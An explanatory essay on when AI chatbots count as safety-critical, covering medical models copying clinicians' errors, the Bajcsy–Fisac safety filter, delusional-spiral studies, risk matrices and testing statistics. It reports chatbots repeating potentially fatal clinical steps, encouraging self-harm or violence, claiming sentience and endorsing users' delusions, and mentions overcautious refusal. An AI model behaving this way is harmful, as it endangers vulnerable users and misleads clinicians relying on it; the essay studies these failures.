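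Misleading reasoning reduced the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting was essentially unaffected. More reasoning made GPT-5 more resistant but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Independent clinicians graded the harmful steps on the World Health Organization's scale, from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to death, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their high settings. Most versions repeated fewer steps as the possible harm became more severe, but GPT-4o repeated steps graded severe (90.2%) about as often as those graded mild (89.8%).

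The researchers ran each case 20 times per version and seem to have counted a step if it appeared in any of the runs, so these percentages don't measure the chance of getting the harmful advice in one conversation. Averaged over all the versions, the figure for potentially fatal steps was 32.1%, but only 5.3% of those steps appeared in more than half the runs. The percentages are also consistent with a set of as few as 27 potentially fatal steps, in which case one step would change a version's score by almost four points. A model may also repeat a harmful step that it would have suggested anyway. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mild harmful steps, but its overlap with the harmful steps barely increased after it saw them.

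No clinician made a decision in these simulations, so the results can't show how many patients such advice would harm. But Lopez and colleagues found a similar pattern of copying when they ran GPT-4o on data from real clinicians working with an AI. The share of runs that repeated at least three of the clinician's next steps rose from 12.6% to 75.2%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

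The results still suggest a serious problem with counting the human and the AI as two independent checks. If a doctor proposes the wrong treatment and the AI repeats it as its own conclusion, she may become more confident because the AI seems to agree with her, and she can't easily tell that its answer came from her own message. Automation bias could then stop her from reconsidering, although the experiment didn't test whether this happens.

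One simple remedy is for a doctor to ask for the AI's opinion before giving her own, as in the first stage of the experiment. Another is to tell the model that the clinician is uncertain. In the three models the researchers tested, this restored accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of expert reasoning. The researchers also propose running the model several times and keeping only recommendations that appear in most of the runs. This would have removed every potentially fatal step for 10 of the 21 versions, but it takes many times more computing and could also remove a correct but unusual suggestion.

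### Can oversight rules do harm?

Many governments require a person to oversee certain AI decisions. In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they had two flaws. First, people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can cite the human reviewer to justify adopting a tool it would otherwise have to reject, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

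Suppose tests showed that the hospital's insulin system recommended a dangerous dose once in every 1,000 cases. A manager might approve it anyway because a pharmacist signs off each prescription, without asking whether the pharmacist has time to read them. If a patient died from a dangerous dose, the pharmacist's signature would make the mistake look like hers.

Others reply that oversight can work when designers account for human limits. Bates argued at the workshop that people working with AI can improve performance more than fully autonomous systems can. HFES cites studies in which people made fewer bad decisions when the AI showed how reliable it was in the current situation. The society also answers part of Green's complaint about blame. It recommends that developers accept liability for how their systems perform, and considers it inappropriate to hold users accountable for failures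 they often cannot anticipate.

Green is right about rules that require only a person's presence, but his objection is weaker against tested oversight. He doesn't propose abandoning review. He wants agencies to show evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it. The society recommends something similar for safety-critical systems, so they disagree more about how often anyone will meet the standard of proof than about the standard itself.

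A hospital could collect some of this evidence by planting errors in the pharmacist's queue, with a later block to stop any planted dose from reaching a patient. She should know that the hospital sometimes does this, but not which prescriptions it has altered. Someone who catches 90% of dangerous doses would catch about 27 out of 30 planted ones. If she catches 15, the hospital should assume that she also misses half of the real errors, and give her more time or better information before it relies on her signature.

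## How can a harmless-looking exchange end in irreparable harm?

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary queue of traffic, and can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the driver brakes with 100 metres of road left, she stops 25 metres short of the queue. If she brakes one second later, she has only 70 metres left and can't avoid hitting the queue, even though the collision is still 3.7 seconds away.

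She passed the point of no return after 25 metres of that extra second of driving. Anyone checking only whether the car had hit something would have noticed no change. Bajcsy and Fisac use a similar example.

The point of no return depends on the road. If rain reduces the car's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 112.5 metres to stop, so 100 metres away is already too late to start braking. It also depends on which harm we mean. A driver who starts braking 70 metres away on the dry road can no longer avoid a collision, but she can still avoid a fatal one. She hits the queue at about 28 km/h, which would damage the car but probably not kill her.

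A conversation, too, can reach a point after which the chatbot can no longer prevent harm. When a child is about to microwave a metal bowl, the chatbot's last chance to help is the last message the child reads before pressing start. At that moment, the whole conversation on the screen may look like ordinary cooking advice.

### A conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac model the exchange as a game in which the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal state all change from turn to turn. For a chatbot, the internal state could be the numbers that encode the conversation so far. At each turn the AI acts, usually by writing something, and the person replies or does something outside the chat, such as buying shares or opening a cupboard. The AI has direct access only to its own state, so it has to estimate the other two from what the person writes and whatever else it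 can observe.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | State of the world | There is a metal bowl in the cupboard and the oven is off |
| *h* | The person's beliefs and intentions | The child thinks any bowl will do |
| *z* | The AI's internal state | The conversation so far, as the model encodes it |
| *A*(*z*) | Human actions that the designers allow for, given *z* | Picking any bowl in the cupboard |
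| *F* | Failure set, as the AI infers it | States in which the child may have come to harm |
| ℓ(*z*) | Safety margin, negative inside *F* | +1 normally, −1 with metal in a running oven |
| *V*(*z*) | Value | The smallest margin the AI can guarantee from now on |

The value of a starting state *z*₀ is:

*V*(*z*₀) = max over AI strategies, min over allowed human strategies, min over times *t* ≥ 0, of ℓ(*z*ₜ)

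This is easiest to read from right to left. For any pair of strategies, one for the AI and one for the person, there is a smallest margin that the interaction ever reaches. The person is assumed to behave in whichever allowed way makes that margin smallest, and the AI uses the strategy that makes this worst-case margin largest. The resulting margin is the state's value, and the safe set contains every state whose value is zero or more.

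The car's margin is its distance to the queue. At 100 metres the value is 25, because the car can stop with 25 metres to spare. At 70 metres the margin is still 70, but the value is −5, because the car would need another five metres to stop. A safety filter therefore checks the value, not just the current margin, before it allows an action.

The formula uses the smallest margin, so a conversation that ends well still counts as a failure if the person went without something she needed along the way. Bajcsy and Fisac use the hostile player for planning, because the AI can't know what users will do and should prepare for the worst behaviour the designers have allowed for. They don't claim that users want to hurt themselves.

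### The metal bowl, worked through

Suppose the chatbot can either recommend "a bowl" or recommend a microwave-safe bowl and warn against metal. The child then chooses a glass or metal bowl and starts the microwave. The margin is +1 at the start because the microwave is off.

| The chatbot's reply | Worst result if the child heeds warnings | Worst result if the child may ignore warnings |
|---|---|---|
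| "Take a bowl" | −1 | −1 |
| "Take a microwave-safe bowl, not a metal one" | +1 | −1 |
| Value of the start | +1 | −1 |

After the first reply, the child might pick either bowl, so the worst result is −1. After the second, a child who follows warnings picks the glass bowl, and the result is +1. The start is in the safe set because the chatbot can choose the second reply, even though the first would lead out of the set. If the child may ignore warnings, both replies can lead to a fire, so the start is outside the safe set.

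Extra turns can make a conversation safer by giving the AI more information and another chance to act. Suppose the child may ignore one warning but not two. The chatbot could warn against metal, ask what the bowl is made of before giving a cooking time, and tell the child to swap a metal bowl for a glass one. If the child waits and answers truthfully, the margin stays at +1 and the start is safe again.

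A negative value doesn't mean that the chatbot is at fault either. A child who ignores every warning could microwave a metal bowl without a chatbot, so the value would also be −1 for a chatbot that refused to discuss cooking. To know how much danger the chatbot adds, designers would have to compare the values with and without it.

Bajcsy and Fisac also give a step-by-step version of the calculation that avoids listing every possible conversation. The value now is the smaller of the current margin and the value after the next exchange. But this version averages over what the AI might observe next. If there were a 90% chance of reaching a state worth +1 and a 10% chance of reaching one worth −1, the average would be +0.8, and the start would count as safe despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. That conflicts with their demand that critical needs be met "at all times". To meet that demand,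 a designer would have to replace the average with the value after the worst possible observation.

### Which human behaviour should designers plan for?

The two columns of the bowl table describe the same chatbot, kitchen and child. They differ only in their operating assumptions, which determine whether the start is safe. A developer could therefore make a system "safe" on paper by assuming that its users are more obedient than they are.

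Aircraft collision avoidance is easier to analyze, because engineers need to consider only the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply. What a person may do after reading a message has no comparable limits. According to Bajcsy and Fisac, control engineers without good models of people have usually assumed the worst, which often makes machines too cautious even in ordinary encounters. For example, a chatbot designed this way might refuse any discussion of microwaves.

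They suggest using a language model to predict a range of plausible human responses, and guaranteeing safety only for those. This could exclude absurd behaviour without requiring an engineer to list every plausible response, but it could also exclude rare behaviour that does occur. If the model never predicts that someone in a psychotic episode will take a metaphor as an instruction, the guarantee doesn't cover that person.

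Bajcsy and Fisac's exclusion for harmful acts that a person commits knowingly is more troubling. It is reasonable for the mountaineer, but someone who intends to die also understands the consequences, so a literal reading would exclude suicide from the safety claim. Yet one of the dangers that Bajcsy and Fisac say motivate their work is a chatbot that fuelled a person's thoughts of self-harm. Designers who use the exclusion should limit it to risks a person accepts for some other purpose, so that the claim still covers self-harm.

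The assumptions also have to remain true as the conversation changes the person. A man might phone his sister if a chatbot suggested it on the first day, but he might not after the chatbot has told him for two months that only it understands him. A safety claim that relies on him phoning her would then fail because of the chatbot's earlier messages.

### Harm that the AI can't detect

A chatbot can meet Bajcsy and Fisac's safety condition even when its user comes to harm, because the harm may happen after the conversation ends. In the popcorn chat they showed GPT-4, the user's last message is "Great, thanks!" If the bowl cracked a minute later, nothing in the chat would show it.

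A very broad list of possible failures would include almost every conversation in which the user stops replying, so no chatbot could satisfy the condition. A narrower one would miss the cracked bowl. Designers have to choose how broad to make the list, and the quality of the guarantee depends on that choice.

An AI can also misunderstand what it does observe. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations from people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, this time with newer chatbots responding. One user wanted to travel the world telling the story of the AI's "inception" and encouraging people to honour their AI's autonomy. The model Qwen3.5-397B wrote in its reasoning that this was an established roleplay in which it could be "alive" through the user's love. It then told the user that this was the mission it had been born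 for.

The user may well have meant the plan literally. If an AI classifies such a message as fiction, a rule against endorsing delusions won't stop it from endorsing one, and it can avoid every failure it recognises while the person's false belief grows stronger. Moore and colleagues found that Qwen often justified its replies as creative writing, metaphor or roleplay. Its written reasoning may not reveal what produced a reply, but a safety monitor that relied on the same classification would make the same mistake.

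### What happens over hundreds of messages?

The evidence on how a person's beliefs change comes from recorded and simulated conversations, because nobody has a formula for it like the one for calculating a car's stopping distance from its speed and brakes.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. In a "delusional spiral", the user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient.

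In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely both to send them and to keep talking. The study has no comparison group of people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, so it can't separate these explanations.

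The study quotes the standard psychiatric definition of delusions, "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". This suggests how a conversation could pass a point of no return without any one message looking dangerous, since a correction that would have worked in the first week might fail in the tenth. There may be no sharp boundary, however, because people hold delusions with different degrees of conviction and can recover.

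The chatbots often responded badly when the danger was explicit. The researchers confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one sentence in the paper gives the second figure as 17%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. We can't tell from the log whether different replies would have saved that person.

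These figures come from people recruited, partly through a support group, because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often chatbots fail in general. They also don't show whether length itself makes the replies worse.

*DelusionEval* tested that more directly, using 589 stretches of conversation, each up to about 20 messages long, from 18 people in the same collection. The researchers gave a model the real transcript up to a user's message, scored its reply, and moved on to the user's next real message. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they repeated the test with up to 400 earlier messages included. With 350 more messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

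That increase is less certain than it looks. Only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages could contribute to the second figure, so the two percentages cover different sets of conversations. The self-harm transcripts came from six people. The researchers scored every reply in a selected stretch, including replies to messages that may not have mentioned suicide, so 41.1% isn't the chance that GPT-5.4 ignores someone who says they want to die.

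However, a separate analysis supports an effect of length, even after allowing for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages raised the share of replies with delusional content by about four percentage points and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about four. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on help with violence or self-harm. A long history therefore seems to weaken GPT-5.4's protective replies without noticeably increasing its help with harm.

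Without the added history, the newer GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o, and discouraged self-harm in 70.0%, compared with 30.0%. But Moore and colleagues found that newer, larger or more deliberate models were not consistently better. Their tests also left out features such as memory between conversations, which could make a deployed chatbot behave differently.

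### Can one reply change the outcome?

In a replay, the user's next message is the same whatever the model says, so the test measures how a model replies at a given point but not what its reply would have led to. To study how the user and the model influence each other, researchers need a user who can react, but they can't ethically try to drive a vulnerable person into a crisis.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to play the user. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another language model rated how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

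The ratings rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Part of this rise comes from the study's design. The researchers told the simulated user to provoke a failure and normally ended the conversation once it had succeeded, so the last reply was often the worst. Such a user resembles the hostile player in Bajcsy and Fisac's game more than a typical customer. The method can therefore find conversations that lead to harm, but it can't estimate how many people have them.

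Some conversations got worse and then recovered. To test whether a single message could cause a recovery, the researchers replaced the first reply rated at least 7 with a safer one and let both versions continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the corrected version, and a modest difference of about 0.4, apparently in points on the ten-point scale, remained over five further turns. The first seriously bad reply was therefore not a point of no return for these simulated users, but correcting it didn't make the rest of the conversation safe.

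Changing the user's message just before the bad reply had a much stronger effect on what the chatbot said. This is consistent with a feedback loop, in which the user's and chatbot's messages influence each other. It also shows how much the conversation's direction depended on the user, which is a poor safeguard when the user is in danger.

*Lost in Delusion*, a 2026 study, simulates 16-turn conversations with 30 invented users whose distress follows one of three set trajectories. The 27 clinicians who rated samples of these conversations mostly found them plausible, but the paper cautions that real distress can fluctuate unpredictably over short periods. A chatbot that copes with a steady decline might miss a sudden one.

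### What the 34.4% figure measures

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a better-known simulation, examined whether conversations with chatbots worsen people's mental state, but used GPT-4o in place of patients. The model played people with depression, delusions or psychosis, and filled in a psychological questionnaire before and after each ten-round conversation with a popular Character.AI character. These characters included a demon and a sadistic villain. The paper reports that mental state deteriorated in more than 34.4% of the simulations.

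The researchers counted any increase in the score, even a single point, as deterioration. The 34.4% figure represents 33 of 96 conversations about depression in one of two conversational styles. It is the lowest of six averages, and the highest is 94.8%, for delusions. Clinicians regard a rise of five points on the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, as meaningful. Between 0% and 29.2% of conversations showed rises that large, depending on the character and the style.

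Even the larger rises are hard to interpret. The depression questionnaire asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, and a ten-round chat can hardly change those two weeks. GPT-4o also used the chat history when it answered the second time, so it may have continued the story of a depressed person who had just met somebody cruel. The researchers reported no comparison with a friendly character or with no conversation at all. The study is useful for finding replies that clinicians should worry about, but it doesn't show that a third of real users get worse.

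### Allegations in court

In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Moore and colleagues, the suits' allegations include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The plaintiffs allege that GPT-4o intensified delusions and suicidal thinking. The filings don't establish that these claims are true.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, to which he had become deeply attached. Qiu and colleagues describe reports that he discussed suicidal thoughts with the chatbot, and an allegation that it encouraged them and suggested harmful actions. If these accounts are accurate, he was already attached to the chatbot when the explicit messages about suicide began, so a safeguard that reacted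 only to such messages would have started late.

Companies have since changed their products. In August 2025 OpenAI described plans to make ChatGPT more empathetic, direct people to services such as crisis lines, and pass conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18. A human reviewer can help only if she reads the conversation while somebody can still reach the user. Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that more empathy may increase emotional dependence on the chatbot even as it reduces openly harmful replies.

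Causation will probably be difficult to prove in such cases, because a transcript records what the chatbot wrote and how the person answered, but not what the person would have done after a different reply. A designer can add a safeguard without settling that question about a past death. She does need to know whether the same kind of exchange could lead to another death, and how much weight to give a possibility that may be remote.

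## How likely must the harm be?

Bajcsy and Fisac's definition of a safety-critical interaction requires only that the violation of a critical need is possible. A man might ask a chatbot to help him write a toast for his brother's birthday. The chatbot suggests a joke about an old girlfriend, who turns out to be at the party, and she leaves upset, drives too fast and crashes. Because this could happen, the definition, read literally, makes the request for a toast safety-critical.

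They deliberately leave out likelihood. Their proposed safety filter prepares for every plausible human response instead of estimating which are most likely. They think this would make the system harder to use for manipulating people and would protect users whose behaviour is rare in the training data.

But calling a harm "plausible" is still a judgement about likelihood. A designer who dismisses the car crash as far-fetched is judging that it is too unlikely to plan for. That judgement should depend on how many people use the system. If one person in 10 million would react strangely to a reply, a trial with 1,000 volunteers will almost certainly miss it. In a service that gives similar replies a billion times a week, it would happen about 100 times a week.

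### If every chatbot qualifies

If almost any open-ended chatbot is safety-critical, a hospital that can thoroughly test only two of its ten chatbots can't use the label to choose which two.

One reply is to narrow the operating assumptions. Khlaaf would do this by assessing the risks of each intended use separately. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for vehicles in general.

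This works when the developer can enforce the limits. A pharmacy chatbot that can only arrange repeat prescriptions is unlikely to give marriage advice. A general chatbot has no such limits. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei's idea of "relational drift", in which people who use a chatbot for other things gradually start asking it about their lives. A company can't prevent this by saying its product is for writing emails. At a minimum, developers shouldn't rule out behaviour they already see in their logs.

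Another reply is to divide the label into grades, as the IEC does with its four safety integrity levels. The toast would get the lowest grade, or none, and the insulin dose one of the highest. This reply is the most useful to the hospital, which can start by testing the interactions with the highest grades. But if the grade depends on likelihood, somebody has to estimate that likelihood, and a developer could use an optimistic estimate to justify not looking any further.

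The third option is to accept that general chatbots are safety-critical. Bajcsy and Fisac seem to accept this, since they write that even a seemingly innocuous chatbot can have catastrophic outcomes. Calling chatbots safety-critical needn't make every conversation cautious, because a filter could check every reply and change very few. The label is also accurate for a service with hundreds of millions of users, because some of them will be in danger in any given week. But it describes the service as a whole, so a designer still has to decide which conversations need the most protection.

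A sensible policy would treat a mass-market chatbot as safety-critical and then grade the conversations within it. It would reserve narrow assumptions for products that can enforce them. Developers would have to look into any possible harm, and its likelihood would help them decide how much work to do on it.

### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

Organisations often grade hazards with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of severity and frequency. The categories can be broad. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so two hazards in the same category can differ a hundredfold in frequency.

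Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that this loss of detail can be serious. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can even rate the smaller of two risks higher, and different people may give the same risk opposite ratings. The blog Eight to Late (2009) goes through Cox's proof.

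A small matrix is enough to show how. Suppose we score frequency and severity from 0 to 1 and call anything below 0.5 low. A hazard that is low on both scales is a low risk, one that is high on both is a high risk, and a mixture is a medium risk. Suppose also that the more severe hazards are rarer, so that the two scores always add up to 0.75. Here are two invented hazards from a city's information chatbot:

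| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends people to a café that has closed | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| Gives the wrong deadline for a housing appeal | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The wrong deadline is seven times as severe and has four times the product, but the city would deal with the café first. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium in the matrix has a smaller product than every hazard rated low, so the city would do better to rank its hazards at random.

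The example depends on more severe hazards being rarer, which is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, but the matrix still put the larger risks in the higher category, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range.

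Vatanpour and colleagues found a wrong ranking in the risk matrix only after they generated extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix rated the real TT virus low, though its frequency of 0.3 and severity score of 10 gave it a risk of 3 (frequency times severity). It rated a made-up infection medium, though a frequency of 0.00021 and a severity of 1,000 gave that infection a risk of only 0.21, about 14 times smaller. They conclude that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions, not to drive them.

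The matrix's ranking in their example is a mistake only if multiplying frequency by severity is the right standard. Someone who cares more about preventing grave infections than many mild ones might prefer the matrix's order. Its ranking in the café example is harder to defend, because the hazard it rates lower is more severe and also scores worse when frequency is multiplied by severity. A developer can reasonably use a matrix to sort minor hazards quickly, but should list grave, irreparable harms separately and set an explicit limit on their probability.

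### How the nuclear industry decides what is acceptable

UK law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) explains how nuclear engineers apply this. An operator has to show that every reasonably practicable safeguard is in place, and that the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle doesn't require anyone to quantify the risk.

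ALARP alone could permit a very dangerous plant if nobody could find a practicable way to make it safer. The risk must therefore also be tolerable, which engineers normally show by calculating the probability of accidents and comparing it with numerical limits.

Mascherona and colleagues apply both tests to the moment when an AI system hands control of a reactor to a person, or takes it back. They want engineers to look for the causes of a failed handover, follow established good practice and add safety margins, and to calculate the probability last, only if required. Engineers can learn from a single case without knowing how often it occurs. For example, at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, staff didn't complete a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod, and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

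Chatbot developers could use the ALARP test now. Suppose a check would cost a company £3 million and probably prevent ten deaths each year. Few people would call £300,000 per death prevented grossly disproportionate, so the company should add the check. The estimate of ten deaths may be rough, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the decision.

A numerical limit is harder to set. Khlaaf points out that engineers can't quantify the failures of machine-learning models as they can for control equipment, which makes it difficult to determine what risk is tolerable. But a limit would suit the idea of a critical need better than ALARP does, because it applies however useful or profitable the system is, while ALARP weighs safety against cost, though with a heavy bias towards safety.

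### What 1 in 10 million means

Suppose the chance that a conversation with a chatbot causes irreparable harm is 1 in 10 million. At a billion conversations a week, that would harm 100 people every week, or 5,200 a year, even though most people would ignore a risk that small.

The risk to an individual also adds up. Someone who has 20 conversations a week has 1,040 a year, and about a 1 in 9,600 chance of irreparable harm over that year.

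This calculation spreads the risk evenly, which is unrealistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If all the harm fell on a group of that size, and its members talked to the chatbot as often as everyone else, their risk would be 1 in 15,000 per conversation.

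Reporting only the average would hide this. The total number of people harmed matters for deciding whether to offer the service, but a claim that the system protects each user's critical needs should be based on the risk to the most exposed users.

### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of irreparable harm is below 1 in 10 million conversations. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 in 10 million, this chance falls to 5% after about 30 million conversations, so the developer needs about that many without a single harm. If one harm occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million.

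At five minutes each, reading 30 million conversations would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,400 people. A service with a billion conversations a week would collect that many in about five hours. It is harder to find out what happened to the users afterwards. If the developer detects only half of the harms, it needs 60 million conversations. And if the true rate is 1 in 10 million, about three people would be harmed while the developer collected the original 30 million.

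The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent. Real ones aren't, because the same person has many of them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes trying to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The user brings the same danger to the second chat, so it isn't a separate test. Suppose the 30 million conversations came from 600,000 people who had 50 each. In the extreme case, where a person's first conversation determines how the other 49 go, the developer has only 600,000 independent observations. These would support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 200,000, which is 50 times weaker than the claim the developer wanted to make.

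All the conversations also use the same model. Khlaaf distinguishes random hardware failures, such as radiation damage to a part, from software failures, which result from the design and can be removed only by changing it. If a model has learned the wrong maximum dose of a rare medicine, it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. Thirty million conversations in which nobody mentions that medicine don't show whether the model has the dose right. When the developer updates the model, some of the earlier evidence may stop applying.

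Testing where harm is most likely needs far fewer conversations. If all the harm fell on 0.15% of users, the developer could support the same overall rate by showing that the rate among those users was below 1 in 15,000, which takes about 45,000 independent conversations. But the developer would have to identify those users correctly, and would miss anyone who was in danger and gave no sign of it. Testing with simulated users would avoid putting real people at risk, but it would show only how the chatbot replies, not whether those replies harm anyone.

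### How many chatbot users are at risk?

OpenAI published three estimates in October 2025. The last column of this table applies them to ChatGPT's more recent figure of 900 million weekly users.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
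| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The message figure in the first row is slightly broader because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so between 0.15% and 0.37% of users showed at least one of the signs. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning in August 2026, and reached the same 1.35 million. This assumes that the share has stayed the same, although both ChatGPT and its users have changed.

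OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially. It has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful number of real cases, and even a small error rate matters when the cases are so rare. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are planning suicide. A system that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 people. The estimated share would be 0.15% instead of the true 0.10%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be planning suicide.

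OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that an update had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its policies on suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. This is a relative change, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations on the subject, the updated model complied with those policies 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version.

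More recent results look better. According to *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends summary of an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm. The figure for an earlier model was 86%.

The 99% is a share of replies, and one person may receive hundreds, so applying the remaining 1% to 1.35 million people doesn't show that ChatGPT fails 13,500 suicidal users a week. Test conversations can also be much harder than ordinary ones. According to *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built its 2025 tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent average use. A reply can also break a policy without hurting anyone, or do harm while complying with it. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies in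 2025, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

### At risk, or harmed by the chatbot?

None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused, because someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide plan may have made the plan before the conversation.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR, she had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents, her closest friend and her therapist, but had written about it to ChatGPT for months. The conversations ran to nearly 1,800 pages. A count like OpenAI's would probably have included her, but it couldn't have shown whether the chatbot made her death more likely, delayed it or had no effect.

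Counting deaths doesn't settle the question either. Digital Trends reports that the *Journal* linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, but notes that this doesn't prove the chatbot caused them. The count includes only cases that reporters knew about, so it could be far too low. But many users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. At an assumed rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, 90,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide each year, some of them shortly after using ChatGPT.

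To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers need to compare its users with people who were in similar danger at the start but didn't use it, or used a different version. The starting danger has to be similar because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already getting worse. Researchers would also have to follow both groups for the same period and get the outcomes from sources outside the chat, such as hospital or death records. Mills Rodrigo notes that distress is hard to separate from chatbot use, and blames much of the wider lack of knowledge on the companies' secrecy.

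Researchers can't ethically assign suicidal people at random to a chatbot that may harm them. But a company introducing a safeguard gradually could choose at random which users get it first, provided it doesn't yet know whether the safeguard works. Suppose 10 in 10,000 at-risk users would normally go to hospital for self-harm within three months, and the safeguard reduces this to 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, the company would need about 350,000 at-risk users in each group. A service with more than a million at-risk users a week could find enough people, but it would need a lawful way to link their accounts to medical records.

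This trial would compare two versions of the chatbot, so it wouldn't show whether users would be better off without either. Even a perfect comparison would show only the net effect. If a chatbot prevented 60 deaths and caused 10, researchers would see 50 fewer deaths. That would be a strong reason to keep it running, but it would still have killed ten people whose lives it must protect under Bajcsy and Fisac's definition.

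## How do laws and regulators draw the line?

A company needs to know which rules apply to its chatbot before launch, without waiting for a trial with 700,000 at-risk users. Legislators have therefore relied mostly on questions a company can answer by then, above all what the system is for. They also use their own labels, such as "high-risk" in the European Union and "high-impact" in US federal agencies. Each label brings duties such as testing, monitoring and human oversight.

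### Two routes to "high-risk" in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 6(2) covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

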